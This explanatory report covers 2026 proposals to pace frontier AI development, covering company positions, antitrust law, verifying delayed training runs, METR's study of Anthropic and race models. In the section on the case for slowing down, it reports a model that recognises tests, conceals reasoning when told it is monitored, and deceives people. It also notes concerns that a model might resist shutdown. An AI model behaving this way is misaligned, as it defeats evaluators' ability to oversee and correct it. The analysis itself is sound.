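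In his one promise about recursive self-improvement, Zuckerberg said Meta had committed most of its computing power to products that serve people instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement", and he invited other labs to do the same. Such a promise could slow research, but it would still let a large company use more computing power for self-improvement than a smaller rival has in total. For example, a company with two million chips could use 900,000 of them for self-improvement, while a smaller rival might have only 500,000 chips altogether.

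He also supported independent evaluators and wanted a larger, more varied group of them. Mathur does not report that he promised the employee-like access that Amodei had proposed.

### Microsoft: regulation first, then pace

Nadella called for "deliberate pacing" on 13 September. The next day Microsoft published a code of conduct for what it calls humanist AI, meaning AI that supports people and does not imitate consciousness. According to PYMNTS, an unnamed source told The Information that Microsoft was also open to letting outside auditors check whether its internal development was consistent with a slowdown. Such an offer would have been more specific than anything from Google or xAI, but Microsoft is not reported to have confirmed it.

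Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, had been cautious about speed for some time. In November 2025 he told Albergotti that "we cannot just accelerate at all costs" (*Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, 2025). He also described himself as an accelerationist willing to give up some capability to keep people in control.

In September 2026 he defended both the debate over a slowdown and the idea of regulation. He told CNBC that the developers' warnings were responsible and not self-interested. He told CNN that the regulation he wanted meant "shared norms and standards to increase safety", but added, "It shouldn't have to slow us down" (NDTV Profit's *Microsoft AI Chief Says China Isn't Excuse To Forego Regulation*).

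In an essay that month, Microsoft's AI chief argued that Anthropic was wrong to train Claude to regard its own consciousness as an open question, because a model that believed it had rights might resist being switched off. TechRadar's *Microsoft's AI chief fires shots at Anthropic* reports that he wanted developers to agree on how to write the documents they use to train a model's character, which they could do without delaying releases.

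The White House replied by putting responsibility back on the companies. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, said that a developer that believed its technology was unsafe "can just stop it". Zuckerberg had similarly said that each lab was free to act. Neither addressed the competitive pressure that had led Amodei to ask for joint limits.

By December, Suleyman was calling for slower development, more restrictions on models, and a complete stop to building any model that people can't control, according to 72news.ru's *Директор Microsoft Сулейман призвал остановить разработку неуправляемого ИИ* (2026). The Russian report relies on a news agency that cited Axios, so his exact words may have changed. It also says that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for tighter regulation in October. There is no report of Microsoft postponing one of its models.

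### The European refusal

Mistral, the French company that is Europe's best-known developer of advanced language models, accused some leading companies in a mid-September statement of using the moment to strengthen their market position and promote rules that favoured them over competitors. Xinhua's *欧洲人士质疑美企提议放缓AI研发是“出于私利”* (2026) collects this and several other European reactions. Florence Loève, who covered the reactions for Reuters, said in an interview for Thanh Niên's *Vì sao châu Âu nghi ngờ lời kêu gọi giảm tốc độ* that the companies differed widely in how wary they were.

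Some objected to slowing down at all. France's economy and finance minister, Roland Lescure, sided with the companies, saying it was plainly self-interested to ask everyone behind you to slow down so that you could stay first. Germany's digital ministry said that stopping AI development was unrealistic and that Europe needed digital sovereignty, meaning control over the technology it depends on. Amodei had not proposed stopping, however.

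Lescure's criticism is fair if a limit also covers companies that are still catching up, but not if it applies only to the most capable models. Amodei's September plan did not settle which companies would have to slow down, so European developers had some reason to fear that they would be included.

Other critics cared more about who would make the rules. Ben Brooks, head of public policy at the German AI start-up Black Forest Labs, said that arbitrary thresholds separating large labs from newcomers would hold back innovation at the frontier. Kristian Kersting, an AI professor at the Technical University of Darmstadt, said it was not real regulation if a few companies defined dangerous AI and chose their own inspectors. Loève also heard calls for regulation based on European standards. People with these views could accept a slower pace if public authorities set it and small developers had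 a say.

Amodei's November outline addresses Kersting's criticism better than his September essay did, because a government agency would set the thresholds and could license the evaluators. It does less to address Brooks's criticism, because Amodei proposed no figures for the thresholds.

Raphaël Auphan, chief operating officer of the Swiss privacy software company Proton, called the proposal entirely self-interested and said the American companies wanted to keep the market dependent on their services. That may be true of some of them, but it is not evidence of whether a slowdown would make AI safer.

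Mistral's later statements show that it wants to build frontier models itself. In October a spokesperson said it would be a strategic mistake for Europe to settle for applying other people's models, because much of the value stays with those who create the technology (mitk.am's *Եվրոպայի առաջնորդները հրաժարվում են առաջատար արհեստական բանականության մրցավազքից* (2026)). The spokesperson was criticizing European leaders such as von der Leyen, who had said Europe did not need to develop the frontier technology. Max Junestrand agreed with her and called hopes of building a competitive European frontier lab wishful thinking. He runs Legora, a Swedish company that sells a legal AI application and so needs its models to be good more than it needs them to be European.

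Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, was especially worried about decisions made abroad. He pointed out that Anthropic had cut off access to Fable and Mythos in June and later restored it, and wrote that "nobody asked our opinion" (ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies*). In November he told Politico that relying on foreign models was a complete trap, because the United States or China might impose export controls (DCNews' *CEO-ul unei companii AI avertizează*). The German government, which was asking its developers for faster progress, had just announced plans to help create at least three leading European AI labs by 2030.

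Mistral has not rejected every limit, since it signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU's Code of Practice.

### Chinese developers

The positions of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, three of China's leading developers, are not established. Xinhua, China's state news agency, quoted no Chinese developer in its article on the European criticism, but that is not evidence that these companies refused to slow down. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Hindustan Times listed among recent models in October, but that is not evidence of a refusal either, since Google also released new models after endorsing pacing. Another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, accepted some limits in writing when it signed the Seoul commitments in 2024.

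### Positions compared

None of the companies below is reported to have committed in writing to a slower pace. Their written promises concern dangerous models, internal checks or the use of computing power.

| Company | Verbal support for pacing | Written commitment | Changed date | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes, from Hassabis | Seoul commitments, EU Code, own framework, White House accord | None reported for pacing | None reported |
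| xAI | Yes, from Musk | Seoul commitments, safety chapter of EU Code, White House accord | None reported | None reported |
| Meta | Only for each lab setting its own pace | Seoul commitments, White House accord, public promise on computing power | Muse, by "several months", before Amodei's essay | Rejects an industry-wide slowdown |
| Microsoft | Yes, from Nadella and later Suleyman | Seoul commitments, EU Code, own code of conduct | None reported | None reported |
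| Mistral | None reported | Seoul commitments, EU Code | None reported | Rejects the American proposal as favouring the leaders |
| Black Forest Labs | None reported | None reported | None reported | Rejects arbitrary thresholds |
| Proton | None reported | None reported | None reported | Rejects the American proposal as self-interested |

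## Whether rivals may agree on a pace, and whether anyone can check it

Hassabis, Musk and Nadella all supported slower progress in September 2026, but none of them promised the others a date. Competitors can break the law by agreeing to delay their products. Even a lawful agreement would work only if each developer could check that the others were keeping to it, and a training run is hard to observe from outside.

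### Why a joint delay can be illegal

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, such as those that limit "technical development". Both rules concern agreements, so a company that postpones a model on its own, as Anthropic did for six weeks, does not break them.

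Suppose two developers each plan to launch a better model in March at the old price. Neither dares to wait, because its customers might leave for the other. If the two agree to launch in June instead, both keep their customers, who spend three more months paying the same price for the older models. The agreement harms customers in much the same way as an agreement to raise prices.

European regulators have punished rivals for agreeing to hold back technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although all three had the technology to do so. AI developers that agreed to slow their releases would have a better motive than the carmakers, whose agreement increased pollution.

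A good motive may not help developers much in an American court if they agree on a pace. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of it. Developers who said that racing one another was unsafe would be making a similar argument.

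European law leaves more room for such agreements. Article 101 exempts an agreement that improves products or promotes technical progress, provided that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction goes no further than necessary and real competition survives. Developers could argue that a safer model is a better product, but they would find it harder to count the benefit to outsiders such as Hugging Face, because the exemption mainly covers benefits to the people who buy the product.

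### Findings, tests and dates

The legal risk depends on what the companies agree about, and it is lowest when they only share safety findings. If OpenAI warns Anthropic and Google about a software flaw, such as the one its agents found in Brotli, they can repair their own systems without delaying any product. Several experts cited a past statement by US antitrust authorities that companies may share cybersecurity information, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The lawyer Evan Miller likewise thinks developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

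A safety finding can also reveal a company's plans. If OpenAI told Anthropic that a model due in March had failed a test and would not be ready before summer, Anthropic would know it had no need to hurry.

A shared test is riskier, though companies in many industries write standards together. Three developers could agree on how to measure hacking ability while each decides what to do with the results. If they also agreed that nobody may sell a model that fails, they could design a test that a smaller rival would probably fail or could not afford to take. Pachocki's thresholds would raise this problem if developers adopted them by agreement, since a company that reached one would have to stop. The arrangement would be easier to defend if an independent body set the pass mark, published its reasons and treated newcomers equally.

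Agreements on release dates or on a minimum interval between models are the hardest to defend because they directly remove rivalry. Amodei's September plan, in which developers would agree on limits to the rate of progress, comes close to such an agreement if the companies set the limits themselves.

### The request for a waiver

Amodei acknowledged the problem in his September essay and wanted the US government to mediate between the developers, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Taken literally, such a waiver would cover talks between companies but not an agreement on when to train or release models. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a much broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

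If the experts are right about existing law, the narrow waiver would mostly reassure companies that were already allowed to talk. Only the broad exemption would protect a joint delay.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, replied at Georgetown University on 15 September. He said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, and that they were seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Mondaq adds that he compared this to digging a moat. He was giving a personal opinion, did not name Anthropic and said that Trump would set AI policy. Even so, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026, for Reuters) reported that his remarks were the first public sign of the administration's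 view.

A month earlier, Ferguson had cited the near-weekly release of new models by companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta as a reason to think competition between developers was working, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Any successful slowdown, whatever its purpose, would weaken that evidence.

Cohere's Aidan Gomez wrote that if AI mattered as much as its developers claimed, a few commercially aligned companies should not write its rules "behind an antitrust waiver". His suspicion, like the European criticism of Amodei's plan, is less convincing against a limit that applies only to the most capable models.

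OpenAI took a different view from Anthropic. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and needed no waiver to do so. Altman had said the day before that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (called SpaceXAI in the complaint). The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, and they ask for a court order against the companies and triple damages (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

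The plaintiffs' lawyers treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' public replies as acceptance. They also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's refusal to wait for one shows they intended to go ahead. Stan notes that the complaint cites only public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses.

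The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). The engineers' case supports this argument. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. That position is hard to reconcile with their use of the employees' July letter as evidence of earlier coordination, because the letter was addressed to the government.

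The plaintiffs will have more difficulty proving that the companies made an agreement. Altman's only specific promise was to host evaluators, which would not delay a release, and Google kept releasing models quickly. The private talks that Lehane mentioned could matter more than the executives' public posts, and the plaintiffs may be able to demand records of those talks if the case survives its early stages.

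To win damages, the plaintiffs must also show that they lost something. If an agreement had delayed better models by three months, and a jury valued the missing improvement at $5 a month for each subscriber, each would be owed $15, tripled to $45. For ten million subscribers, that would total $450 million. If no model arrived late because of an agreement, they would be owed nothing. None of the four companies had responded to the allegations by 19 September.

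### Encouragement and legal requirement

Several governments spoke favourably of pacing in 2026, but political support is a poor defence for companies that agree on a pace. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies had jointly bought up surplus petrol to keep prices high. They said federal officials had known of the scheme and approved. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had set out a formal way to get approval and they had not used it.

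The European Court of Justice made a similar distinction in *Consorzio Industrie Fiammiferi* (2003), a case about Italian match manufacturers who divided production among themselves. Companies cannot be penalized for obeying a national law that leaves them no room to compete, but they remain responsible for an agreement that the law merely encourages or makes easier.

Von der Leyen offered to support the developers, but they could not rely on her speech to protect them under Article 101 if they agreed on a shared launch calendar in Brussels. The Commission enforces that article, so it might later have to investigate the pacing it had offered to help with. EU law lets the Commission formally declare, in the public interest, that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement, but her speech did not do that. The labs would be safer if each dealt with the Commission separately and made its own decision,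 as OpenAI did with the US government over GPT-5.6.

The US Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but that would not stop subscribers from suing. The plaintiffs in *Buist* say that no waiver exists, that Congress has passed no exemption and that no agency has compelled the companies to slow down.

A statute that imposed the same waiting period on every developer would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying a law instead of an agreement and could do so without discussing release dates with rivals. Amodei's November outline takes this approach, with an agency setting the thresholds. The antitrust problem is greatest for voluntary pacts like the one Amodei proposed first.

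### Confirming that a training run started late

Somebody has to check a slowdown, whether it comes from an agreement or a statute. To confirm that Anthropic moved its training run from November to January, an inspector would have to establish when the run was originally due to start, when it did start, and why the date changed.

The original plan is the easiest of these to fake. A company could claim that it had planned to start a training run in November, when it could not have started before January, and then take credit for waiting. The inspector would need dated documents from before the decision, such as chip reservations and staff assignments, and would need to check whether the training data and software were ready in November. In future, a developer could give its schedule to an outsider in advance, which would make a later change easy to prove.

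Computing records would help establish when a training run actually started. Pretraining keeps a very large number of chips working in step for weeks, while customer use rises and falls with demand. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. Together they perform about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations a day, so a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations takes 58 days. If the developer secretly began two weeks early on a tenth of its chips, it would complete only about 2.4% of the run in that time, so cheating on a scale small enough to overlook would gain it very little.

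The records are less clear about what the chips were doing. A developer might describe the early part of a large run as an experiment, or use the chips for reinforcement-learning training while pretraining was officially on hold. Telling these activities apart requires access to the software and to people who can explain it.

Staff could also explain why the release date moved. A shortage of chips and a deliberate delay may leave similar computing records, but the engineers involved would usually know which had happened. An inspector would have to interview them without a manager present and protect anyone who contradicted the company's account.

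To check Anthropic's 14-day rule, an inspector would need a log of the jobs that used a new model during the two weeks, with enough detail to tell safety work from work on future models. Total compute use would show only that the model had been running.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's investigation of Anthropic showed how much an outsider with good access can learn about a developer's speed. METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, how much of any speedup came from AI, and what might limit the speedup.

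thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's description of its evidence. The investigators saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training efficiency and computing power, records of code written, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key employees, though the questions excluded some sensitive subjects. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information.

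METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure was as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. The public evidence is mainly an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about as much in one year as in the previous two.

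METR attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called that number very uncertain. Employees told the investigators that models helped mainly by assisting human researchers, not by doing research on their own. In informal polls, staff with access to the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR gave these answers little weight because people had answered quickly and because one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

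The twofold estimate could be too high or too low. Benchmarks mostly use tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate how much the models have improved at messier work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look fast by comparison. The estimate could prove too low if AI takes over more of the research and progress speeds up again. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but its understanding of the obstacles changed several times during the work, and some of its staff disagreed about the findings (Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

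The redactions are a more serious weakness. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the roughly 100-page report, and it cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say that material was missing and which findings depended on it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). The second reason makes sense for a company that wants the field to slow down, but also for one that wants to keep its lead. thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

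METR's access still let it correct Anthropic's public account. It had read the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic published in August, and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the section on automated research in an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged that the evidence did not adequately support the section's conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey.

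These criticisms are some evidence that METR is independent. It does not accept payment for its risk assessments, but it discloses in *Featured Research* that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it access to their models and free use of them. METR needs developers' permission to do its work, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them.

The study also helps show how much postponing a run can slow a company. If Anthropic made no progress for six weeks of a year and worked at twice its old speed for the other 46, it would still make 92 weeks' worth of progress at the old rate. At METR's low figure of 1.3 times the old speed, it would make about 60 weeks' worth, which is more than a normal year. The real postponement stopped only pretraining, so it probably slowed progress less than a full stop would have. An inspector could therefore confirm that the run started late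 and still find that the company was moving faster than in 2025.

### What evaluators and computing records could miss

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. This is a serious problem for any plan to verify pacing by monitoring data centres alone, because an inspector who watched only the growth of Anthropic's computing power could not have told that its rate of progress had doubled. Compute monitoring can help catch a forbidden training run, but it misses improvements in how a company uses the chips it has.

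Embedded evaluators could see some of those improvements. Constantin describes them as having permissions close to those of the staff who assess risk internally. Such an evaluator could read the training schedule before a delay and notice when a team quietly resumed work. In METR's study, for example, the investigators could identify three unreleased models and say when Anthropic finished training each of them, between July and October (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

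McCandlish said that METR's work was separate from the embedded evaluators but showed why they were a good idea. That work also shows that the evaluators' terms would have to settle how much evidence a developer could remove from their reports. If a developer could remove most of it, rivals would have to take the evaluators' word for their findings. A short public statement might be enough for some purposes. For example, an evaluator could confirm that a training run had begun on or after an agreed date without revealing the model's size or how the company trained it.

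Evaluators can also miss things that nobody has told them or written down, and they cannot inspect a company that refuses to admit them. A joint slowdown would need evaluators at every leading developer. If one organisation evaluated two rivals, it would have to keep each one's plans from the other, because competitors can break competition law by exchanging information through a third party. Reporting only whether each company had kept its promise would reveal much less than sharing a calendar of training runs.

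## The arguments for and against slowing down

A slowdown could be a mistake even if it were lawful and easy to verify. Supporters say that safety researchers and lawmakers need more time. Opponents expect that rivals would catch up in that time and that the largest companies would shape the rules in their own favour.

### What people would do with the time

Amodei wants researchers to spend the extra time studying current models. These models can already deceive people and attack computers, so researchers can examine this behaviour directly.

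One argument for slowing down is that safety researchers need time to catch up. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes safety tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in which the model recognised about half the time that it was being tested. A model that notices a test may behave well only for that reason. When testers told Astra that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. By Rodriguez's account, the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway.

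Extra time helps only if safety research makes progress during it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of ability by almost two-thirds. Gan chose that rate to fit a scenario and did not measure it. In the same model, a delay could add danger if safety research achieved nothing, because people would spend longer living with systems that were already risky.

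In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues that pausing too early would halt the field at a time when safety work achieves relatively little, and would keep researchers from finding out when the dangerous period begins. He or she prefers limits that officials can tighten or loosen, such as a cap that rises over time.

Defenders could also use a delay to prepare. The introduction to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* suggests improving security around biology laboratories before AI models get better at designing viruses. That would probably take much longer than six weeks, so it is an argument for a long delay, or for giving defenders a new model well before the public.

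Institutions adapt even more slowly. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. But a legislature that gets two more months may take two months longer to decide. In Overcoming Bias' *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that a "pause" could last for as long as regulators stayed worried, because he sees little sign that researchers are close to a big improvement in controlling AI.

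Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, draw a more modest conclusion from the same uncertainty. They want the US government to take steps now that would make a slowdown possible later and would have little downside if the danger proved exaggerated.

### Why competitors find it hard to wait

Supporters want a common rule because they think competition leads companies to cut testing short. Rodriguez argues that every week one company waits, its rivals can win customers, investors and researchers with a better model.

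Like Zuckerberg, Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks thinks that customers and the threat of lawsuits already push developers towards caution (post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026). thezvi and Amodei both want companies to stay liable for harm but doubt that this is enough. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth.

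Amodei also hopes for a "race to the top", in which developers compete to be responsible. In his second pacing essay, he says he asks new employees who joined because of a particular safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best if Anthropic is in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. thezvi thinks this is a bad trade-off if Anthropic's own standards are too low.

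*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e, for "enmity", measures how much the team would mind losing. At e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad to the team as a disaster.

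Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, and one of them considers cutting its safety level by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and there is a disaster half the time. With five teams, the risk rises to 80%. With two teams that mind losing only half as much (e = 0.5), both choose complete safety.

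One model of an AI race assumes that a disaster is no worse for a team than victory by the rival it hates most. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption in a model of two countries, because losing control of AI could do far more harm than winning would do good. The paper describes a situation called Trust, in which both countries prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears that the other will race while it waits.

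An example with invented numbers shows how the risk of disaster can change developers' incentives. Two developers compete for a market worth 100 points, and each can race or wait until its safety work is finished. If they make the same choice, they get 50 points each. If only one races, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. Each developer that races also has some chance of causing a disaster, which leaves both with nothing. The table gives their average scores at two levels of risk.

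| Developer A | Developer B | Scores (A, B) if racing carries a 20% risk | Scores (A, B) if racing carries a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Waits | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Races | Waits | 72, 8 | 45, 5 |
| Waits | Races | 8, 72 | 5, 45 |
| Races | Races | 32, 32 | 12.5, 12.5 |

At a risk of 20%, A does better by racing whether B waits (72 points against 50) or races (32 against 8). The same is true for B, so both race and get 32 points each, when they would have got 50 each by waiting. At a risk of 50%, A does better by waiting if B waits (50 against 45) but by racing if B races (12.5 against 5). Each will therefore wait if it is confident that the other will. With these payoffs, that is true for risks between about 44% and 80%. Above 80%, each does better by waiting whatever the other does.

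A binding rule can make waiting the better choice. If the government fines a developer 30 points for racing, then at 20% risk a lone racer gets 42, less than the 50 it would get by waiting. If both race, each gets 2, but either could get 8 by waiting. Both therefore wait, and both are better off than without the rule. At 50% risk, a fine of 8 points is enough. If inspectors catch only half of the violations, the fines must be twice as large.

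The boundaries between the three ranges depend on the payoffs. In the repeated two-company game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), they are about 52% and 92%. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find the same three ranges when two companies can speed up, pause and resume at any time. They conclude that self-interested companies could restrain themselves without a government if the danger were great enough.

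Two models give different results on secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues found that a race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, this knowledge raises the risk of disaster from a half to two-thirds, because the leader takes more risks if it can see a rival close behind. Fudenberg and Koh found that hiding new capabilities makes pacing harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. Their model lets firms respond to each other, while the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption fits AI companies better, since they can change their plans from month to month.

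Gan quantifies the incentive with a scenario in which three competing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms human experts in every scientific field. A common rule would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. These results depend on the 18 months and the 75%, which are assumptions. If only one developer adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less than under a common rule.

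### The arithmetic of delay

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*, that length has been doubling about every four months, or 122 days. If all progress stopped for d days and then resumed at the old rate, the tasks models could complete on any later date would be shorter by a factor of 2^(d/122) than without the pause.

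The table applies this to a date on which models would otherwise have completed 12-hour tasks. It also compares each delay with two leads based on Epoch AI estimates. The best closed models are about four months ahead of open-weight ones. American models have been about seven months ahead of Chinese ones on average, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*.

| Delay | Growth forgone | Task length instead of 12 hours | Share of a 4-month lead | Share of a 7-month lead |
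|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.08 times | 11.1 hours | 11% | 7% |
| 42 days | 1.27 times | 9.5 hours | 34% | 20% |
| 60 days | 1.41 times | 8.5 hours | 49% | 28% |
| 90 days | 1.67 times | 7.2 hours | 74% | 42% |

The assumed doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete may be too long. Outlook Business reports that Claude managed tasks of about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in April 2026, which works out to a doubling every 3.3 months. At that rate, a 90-day delay would forgo a 1.85-fold increase in task length.

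But nobody has proposed stopping all progress for these periods. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by two or three days, because the company's other research continues. He suspects that his model slightly underestimates the effect. By the formula above, a delay of two or three days forgoes less than 2% of growth.

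He expects more from Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, because it applies again to each new frontier model. If it stayed in place throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of research by about two months and that of office work by three and a half to five months. These are middle estimates from very wide ranges.

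A delay at one company may not slow the frontier, since the frontier is whatever the best model can do, whoever made it. If the leading developer is 30 days ahead of its closest rival and waits 42 days, the rival catches up after 30, so the frontier is delayed by only 30 days. If the second-place company waits instead, the frontier isn't delayed.

### Whether rivals would catch up

The shares of the lead in the table are calculated as if China gains a day for every day the United States waits. ChinaTalk argues that China would gain less, because Chinese developers make much of their progress by following American ones. They train their models on the answers of American models (distillation) and copy methods that have already worked elsewhere.

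ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind the United States without American work to follow, instead of six or seven. The estimate relies on work by the Institute for Progress. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, and distillation closes about half of that gap. Other estimates of distillation's effect vary considerably.

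If American developers trained new models at the usual speed but released them six months later, Chinese developers would have six months' less material to copy, and the true gap might stay the same or even widen. If the Americans slowed their training, they would lose part of their lead, though according to ChinaTalk probably not all of it.

The argument is weakest for programming, where, according to ChinaTalk, Chinese developers have copied the most and are closest to the frontier. Programming is also the skill that matters most for AI research. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one index in November. A single index may overstate a model's ability, but this result is hard to reconcile with a gap of seven months or more in every field.

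Amodei would rely partly on chip controls to hold China back during a slowdown. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* compares his plan to a scenario in Roussel and colleagues' model in which the leader pauses while the country behind sprints to overtake it. The newspaper argues that the sprint ends only when that country grows more afraid of a catastrophe, and that Amodei says far more about chips than about persuading Beijing. Chip controls could still help, since a country further behind has less chance of winning.

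Persuading Beijing looks difficult. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

### Later benefits and idle chips

Amodei takes the harm from delay seriously. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Rodriguez replies that people could keep using existing models during a slowdown, which could still transform medicine and science. That reduces the harm from delay, but some discoveries may need a better model.

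Suppose that better models would save 10,000 lives a day once they arrived. A 90-day delay would then mean 900,000 deaths that the models could have prevented. If the danger is a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people, the delay would be expected to save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of that catastrophe by more than about one in 9,000. People who think a delay would make AI even slightly safer will readily accept it on those terms, while those who think it would make no difference, or would hand the lead to a more reckless developer, will see no benefit to justify the deaths.

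Developers may also recover some of the lost time. Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months regardless of the pace of research. If a law delayed a 60-day training run by six months, the developer would then have twice as many chips and could finish the run in 30 days. The model would arrive about five months late instead of six. A six-week delay would give the developer about 17% more chips, and the model would be about 33 days late instead of 42.

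Researchers call the capacity that goes unused during a restriction an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that an overhang leads to a sudden jump only if the restriction ends abruptly and developers can then largely catch up with where they would have been without it. Officials could avoid an abrupt end by raising a limit gradually.

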